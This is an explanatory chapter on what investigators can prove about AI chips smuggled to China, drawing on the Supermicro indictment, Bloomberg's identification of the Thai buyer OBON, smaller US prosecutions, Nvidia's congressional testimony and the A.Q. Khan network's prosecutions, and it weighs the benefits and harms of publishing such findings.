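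## Proof and consequences: what an exposure establishes and what follows

Prosecutors need more than a national total to charge someone. They have to connect a named person with particular goods and show what that person knew. Journalists and researchers work to a looser standard, but when they name a company, readers need to know how much of that they have shown.

### A ladder of proof

Findings about diverted chips can be placed on five rungs according to what they establish.

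| Rung | What the investigator can show | Examples | What may still be innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Figures or descriptions that do not fit together | Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips; the "storage chassis" priced like AI servers | Storage, late installation or a clerk's error |
| Lead | Several links between a named company and known suspects | The 46 Pakistani firms that C4ADS selected; Taantu, the trader that took over from Odyssey | An honest firm can share a supplier or an address |
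| Documented presence in China | A restricted chip on the mainland | The nearly 400 servers that reporters identified by serial number | The chip may have entered before a ban or under licence |
| Documented route | Records linking the first sale to the machine in China | The 22 Dell servers sold to Aperia | The first buyer may have resold them in good faith |
| Knowledge and intent | Evidence that someone knew a licence was necessary and evaded the rule | Messages and admissions in criminal cases | Very little |

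Most of what outsiders have found belongs on the three lower rungs. Even the Dell case barely reaches the fourth, because nobody has explained how the servers got from Singapore to Shanghai. C4ADS found 50 shipments in customs data that show restricted chips leaving for Hong Kong and China, but not what the first buyer had told the seller.

For nuclear goods the third rung is presence in the end user's plant, as with the American pressure gauges in the photographs of Natanz.

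Investigators do not have to establish the levels of proof in order. American prosecutors can charge people with conspiring to smuggle chips even if no chip ever left the country, so a case can have strong evidence of intent even though no chips reached China. An unexplained gap, by contrast, is still only an anomaly even if it amounts to 50,000 chips.

### What records cannot show

C4ADS said that it was not accusing the companies in its 2020 report on Pakistan and India of breaking the law. It was right to present its evidence only as a lead, because its shipment records could not show whether the goods needed a licence or whether the exporter had one, and a suspect's supplier may also have honest customers.

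Private researchers often cannot get further because the remaining evidence is in company files, bank records and private messages. Prosecutors can obtain these with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify. They can also seize goods before they leave port and offer a defendant a lighter sentence in return for testimony.

The US investigation Operation Gatekeeper illustrates the difference. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, falsified shipping papers for Nvidia chips and received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. Officials seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. In a related case, the paperwork allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts, so a researcher searching customs data for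 "H100" would have missed them.

Journalists can sometimes persuade an insider to talk, as Bloomberg did when a person familiar with Dell's sales checked serial numbers for it. But that person could choose what to disclose, and readers cannot examine the records.

### Supermicro and the Thai buyer

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives of a South-East Asian company order servers and prepare false records naming the company as the user. A logistics firm then allegedly repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly discussed quantities and Chinese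 delivery addresses in encrypted messages and deceived inspectors.

News reports on the case sometimes merge two amounts. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The total diverted is probably well above $510 million, since prosecutors also write of "massive quantities" overall, but they have not claimed that every server was diverted. Epoch AI's low estimate is that half of the servers were diverted, which would be about $1.25 billion worth.

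Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. His plea makes the existence of the scheme much harder to dispute, but it does not settle what Liaw did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer pointed to a grand jury subpoena that might help the defence.

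Reports conflict on whether Chang has appeared in court. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March, Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, and UA.News, relaying the *Taipei Times* in October, wrote that he had still not appeared. Supermicro faces no charges. After an independent review, the company said in August that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

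Prosecutors called the buyer only "Company-1". In May 2026 Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, the Bangkok start-up whose lack of data-centre space had worried American officials. The name came from people familiar with the matter. Reporters then compared OBON's imports, as compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, with the dates in the indictment:

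- Supermicro audited the customer and paused shipments in October 2024, after sales to it had reached nearly $100 million in a single quarter. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply.
- The imports climbed steeply in April and May 2025, the months in which prosecutors say the $510 million worth of servers went to China.
- They had slowed again before Supermicro's compliance staff ordered another review that summer.

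Few other Thai companies are likely to fit all of this, so the import data supports the identification well. It gives much weaker support to Bloomberg's other claim, that some of the servers went to Alibaba, which rests on the anonymous sources alone. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report. American authorities have not publicly accused either company.

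### Smaller American cases

The other cases involve much smaller sums, and in some of them the chips never reached a buyer. The table gives the main ones.

| Case | Goods | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro insiders | $2.5 billion sold to one buyer, at least $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, with sentencing set for February 2026 |
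| Gong and Yuan, linked to Operation Gatekeeper | Nvidia chips relabelled and declared as computer parts | Charges announced in December 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s shipped; ten computers with H100s and 50 H200s stopped | Four people charged; forfeiture of the 50 H200s sought |
| Kelly, Zheng and English | Orders for 750 and then 500 servers, both unsuccessful | Arrests and surrenders in March 2026 |

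Janford Realtor, the company in the Florida case, was supposedly a property business in Tampa. Prosecutors allege that it sold no property and served as a front for sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, as defendants. The 400 A100s would make up 50 eight-chip servers. A company register would have given the firm's name and address, and possibly its directors, but a careful seller should have asked why an estate agency was ordering AI servers.

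The last case in the table shows that intent can be documented even when no chips are diverted. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for China. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that order and the next one, for 500 servers. Prosecutors have the group's chats. When Matthew Kelly drafted a pitch mentioning Chinese buyers, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and warned of attracting the American government's attention. Trade databases would have no record of this, since nothing had shipped.

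### Who got there first

On the public record, officials or companies noticed these schemes before journalists did. Supermicro's compliance staff questioned the Thai account in 2024, and BIS asked for a hold on shipments in August 2025, seven months before the charges and nine months before Bloomberg named OBON. In Florida, officers stopped two of the alleged attempts in progress. Nvidia says its checks have led to prosecutions, and its spokesperson cited a thwarted scheme through Thailand.

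Officials were also first to investigate Megaspeed. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the government's timeline, in which the inquiry opened a year before *The New York Times* and Bloomberg published their findings. The departments confirmed this publicly only on 17 November 2026, eight days after Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the inquiry had stalled. Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026) also places the official clarification after the press report. Reporters seem to have forced the government to account for an investigation it had already begun.

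This record is biased because prosecutors rarely say what first drew their attention, and a tip from a newspaper or think tank might never appear in a court file. The open resale market in China is a better example of outsiders finding something first. Reporters had described it in detail by the summer of 2024, when Nvidia was still disputing that it existed on any scale.

Outsiders can use court filings in ways the authorities did not intend. Bloomberg used the dates in the Supermicro indictment to test an identification. Prices in court papers help reporters judge whether a vaguely described shipment could contain AI servers. Epoch AI based much of its diversion estimate on prosecutors' allegations, and advocates cite the same cases when they call for new ones.

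Repetition can make one claim look like several. If an official briefs a reporter, a researcher enters the report in a table and a senator cites the table, there is still only one source. Charges in court papers remain allegations until a defendant pleads guilty or a jury reaches a verdict, and they cover only the smuggling that officials found.

### What did Nvidia know?

For years Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the company's chips were being diverted to China, telling Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had found "no diversion" there. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports that Republican congressman John Moolenaar said in December 2026 that Huang had dropped his "longstanding argument that chip smuggling is 'fake news'". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said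 about China* (2026) contrasts Huang's earlier assurances with nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning on 1 December 2026, in which he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall.

Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He blamed the length of the supply chain, saying the chips had leaked "from our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia was still looking into whether Megaspeed smuggled chips and had found no proof that it did.

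His 2025 denial is hard to defend, because Nvidia had a specific reason for doubt by then. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his testimony that the general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. That was in June 2025, five months before the interview. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* notes that Huang said he had learned of the listing only "sometime later" and of the reasons for it that same week. If so, his statement may have been sincere, but Nvidia knew it had not been able to check everything, so it could not claim that no chips had been diverted.

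On 17 November 2026, 15 former officials and policy specialists wrote to the attorney general, Todd Blanche, asking him to examine this question, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), an NBC News report carried by ChinaTechNews. They want to know whether Nvidia kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, organised the letter, and its evidence consists largely of cases that the Justice Department had already brought.

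The phrase about blindness matters legally because, under American export rules, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. But officials would have to show that Nvidia went ahead with a particular sale despite having strong grounds to suspect it, and general knowledge that smuggling exists is not enough.

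Nvidia's best argument is that the government never formally warned it. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that shipments to a given customer need a licence. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes Nvidia as saying that it received no such letter about Megaspeed and stopped selling voluntarily. Gioino observes that this makes Huang's defence easier and creates a problem for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department had been suspicious since 2024. Commerce's request for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 was at least an informal warning, and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed the next month. Hardware kept reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary afterwards, which is more awkward for Nvidia because somebody in its supply chain was still selling it.

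The letter has not led to a known investigation of Nvidia. Blanche said in late November that he had no reason to call the company "anything but a good corporate citizen", and The Straits Times reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness. Senator Tim Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. That list would help show who had been warned about which customers.

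### Light sentences for Khan's associates

By 2005, investigators knew far more about the Khan network than anyone has yet published about chip smuggling, and they had most of the evidence on the ladder. The courts still imposed fairly light punishments.

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Henk Slebos | Dutch supplier to Pakistan | One year in prison, eight months of it suspended (2005) |
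| Gerhard Wisser | Businessman in South Africa who arranged Tradefin's work for Libya | Guilty plea; 18 years, all suspended, with three years' supervision (2007) |
| Daniel Geiges | Wisser's engineer | Guilty plea; 13 years, all suspended (2008) |
| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer accused over the Libyan order | Five and a half years (2008) |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Swiss suppliers | 50 and 41 months (2012) |
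| Friedrich Tinner | Their father | Two years, suspended (2012) |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organiser in Dubai | Held in Malaysia without trial until 2008 |
| A.Q. Khan | Head of the network | Pardoned in 2004; house arrest until 2009 |

The Tinner brothers had already spent that long in custody, so neither returned to prison. Johan Meyer, whose factory made the South African equipment, testified for the state and escaped prosecution. The Chinese businessman who supplied gauges to Iran got nine years from an American court, more than anyone in the table served.

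Secrecy explains some of this. Judges in Mannheim halted Lerch's first trial in 2006 because the defence had not seen all the evidence, and he was convicted only at a second trial in Stuttgart. The Swiss government destroyed files in the Tinner case in 2007, including weapon designs, while prosecutors were still preparing the case. Governments that had used intelligence to find the network did not always want a court to examine their methods, and the Tinners' work for the CIA made an open trial even more awkward.

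The same could happen with chips. American officials reportedly learned about Alice Huang's contacts with Chinese intelligence through surveillance, and prosecutors may be unable to use such material in public. A Megaspeed case built on invoices and customs records would be easier to try.

### What publication achieves

Publication does not cause every government action that follows an investigation. Arterburn and colleagues' methods flagged at least ten companies that the US government later blacklisted, but those listings came before the study was published in 2021, so publication cannot have caused them. C4ADS may have influenced the listings by passing names to officials privately. If officials instead reached the same conclusion from their own intelligence, the listings show only that the method worked.

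Some suppliers also acted before any article appeared. Dell cut off Aperia in February 2025 and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed that June, months before the newspapers published their findings from Megaspeed's import records.

The effects of the coverage in November 2026 are clearer. Within about three weeks, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, Nvidia's board set up a committee on export controls, and Nvidia made location software compulsory for neoclouds abroad. Prosecutors sent Nvidia further subpoenas, and BIS tightened the rules for five countries and for rented computing. Nobody can separate the influence of the chip reporting from that of an affair between a chief executive and a suspected intelligence contact. The affair probably did more to get politicians' attention, but the customs records and loan filings gave them something specific to ask about.

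Publication can also make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance later. Before Bloomberg's December 2025 article, a distributor selling to Megaspeed could plausibly have said it had heard nothing about missing chips. Afterwards, a distributor who said so would have to explain why it never searched for the customer's name. A court might not accept a newspaper report as proof of knowledge, but a prosecutor could use it to show what a reasonable seller would have checked. Publishing may be the most useful thing outsiders can do about chips, because it can have this effect even when they can't show where a machine went.

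### What publication can cost

Publicity also warns the people under investigation. Albright and Hinderstein suspected that early news of the *BBC China* seizure led members of the Khan network to destroy records. In the Supermicro case, BIS stopped shipments in August 2025 without announcing it. According to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during an inspection that December. Those statements probably became part of the obstruction charge he later admitted. If a newspaper had named OBON that autumn, officials might never have obtained that evidence.

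Staying silent can also do harm. American agencies watched Khan's network for years while it went on selling, and BIS opened its Megaspeed inquiry about a year before Nvidia stopped supplying the company. An outsider who holds back a story at an official's request cannot tell whether the delay is protecting a case or hiding a failure to pursue one.

Once blacklisted or exposed, a trader can change names, as Karl Lee did repeatedly and the suppliers in Islamabad and the Emirates did within months. Researchers can often follow these changes because the same people, addresses and customers reappear. Losing a source of information is worse for them. After *The New York Times* explained how it had looked up serial numbers from Chinese loan filings on manufacturers' websites, borrowers could leave the numbers out and manufacturers could restrict the lookup pages. The reporters could have kept the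 method secret, but then readers would have had to take the findings on trust.

Insiders take a more personal risk. Frits Veerman lost his job after he reported Khan, and a Shenzhen trader who shows a reporter his order book may now face pressure from both Beijing and his suppliers.

Publication can also harm companies that did nothing wrong. In the earlier illustration, when diversion was rare, only 14 per cent of the flags were correct, so an investigator who published the whole list would accuse about six honest firms for each guilty one. A bank or supplier that searches for a customer's name may drop that customer without reading the caveats, and a small trading firm may not survive the loss.

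Bloomberg's OBON report shows how hard it is to avoid harming bystanders. Siam AI, Thailand's flagship AI cloud company, grew out of OBON, and the two shared a chief executive in 2024, so readers could easily conclude that Siam AI was part of the scheme. The chief executive said he had left OBON and that Siam AI was not involved. The company later said it had its own headquarters and did not share an office with OBON, a statement Bloomberg added after publication. Bloomberg also reported that the lobby directory at OBON's official address listed Siam AI but not OBON. That detail is true and suggestive, but it is weak evidence of where the servers went.

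Investigators can limit this harm by telling readers how much their evidence establishes. They can report that a company "imported 136,000 chips, of which inspectors found 86,000," which is accurate and still damaging enough to call for an explanation. Nobody has published the evidence needed to say that it "smuggled 50,000 chips." Asking the company for its explanation before publishing is fair, and it also helps establish the facts, since a seller with a good answer can often produce an invoice or a lease that no database contains.
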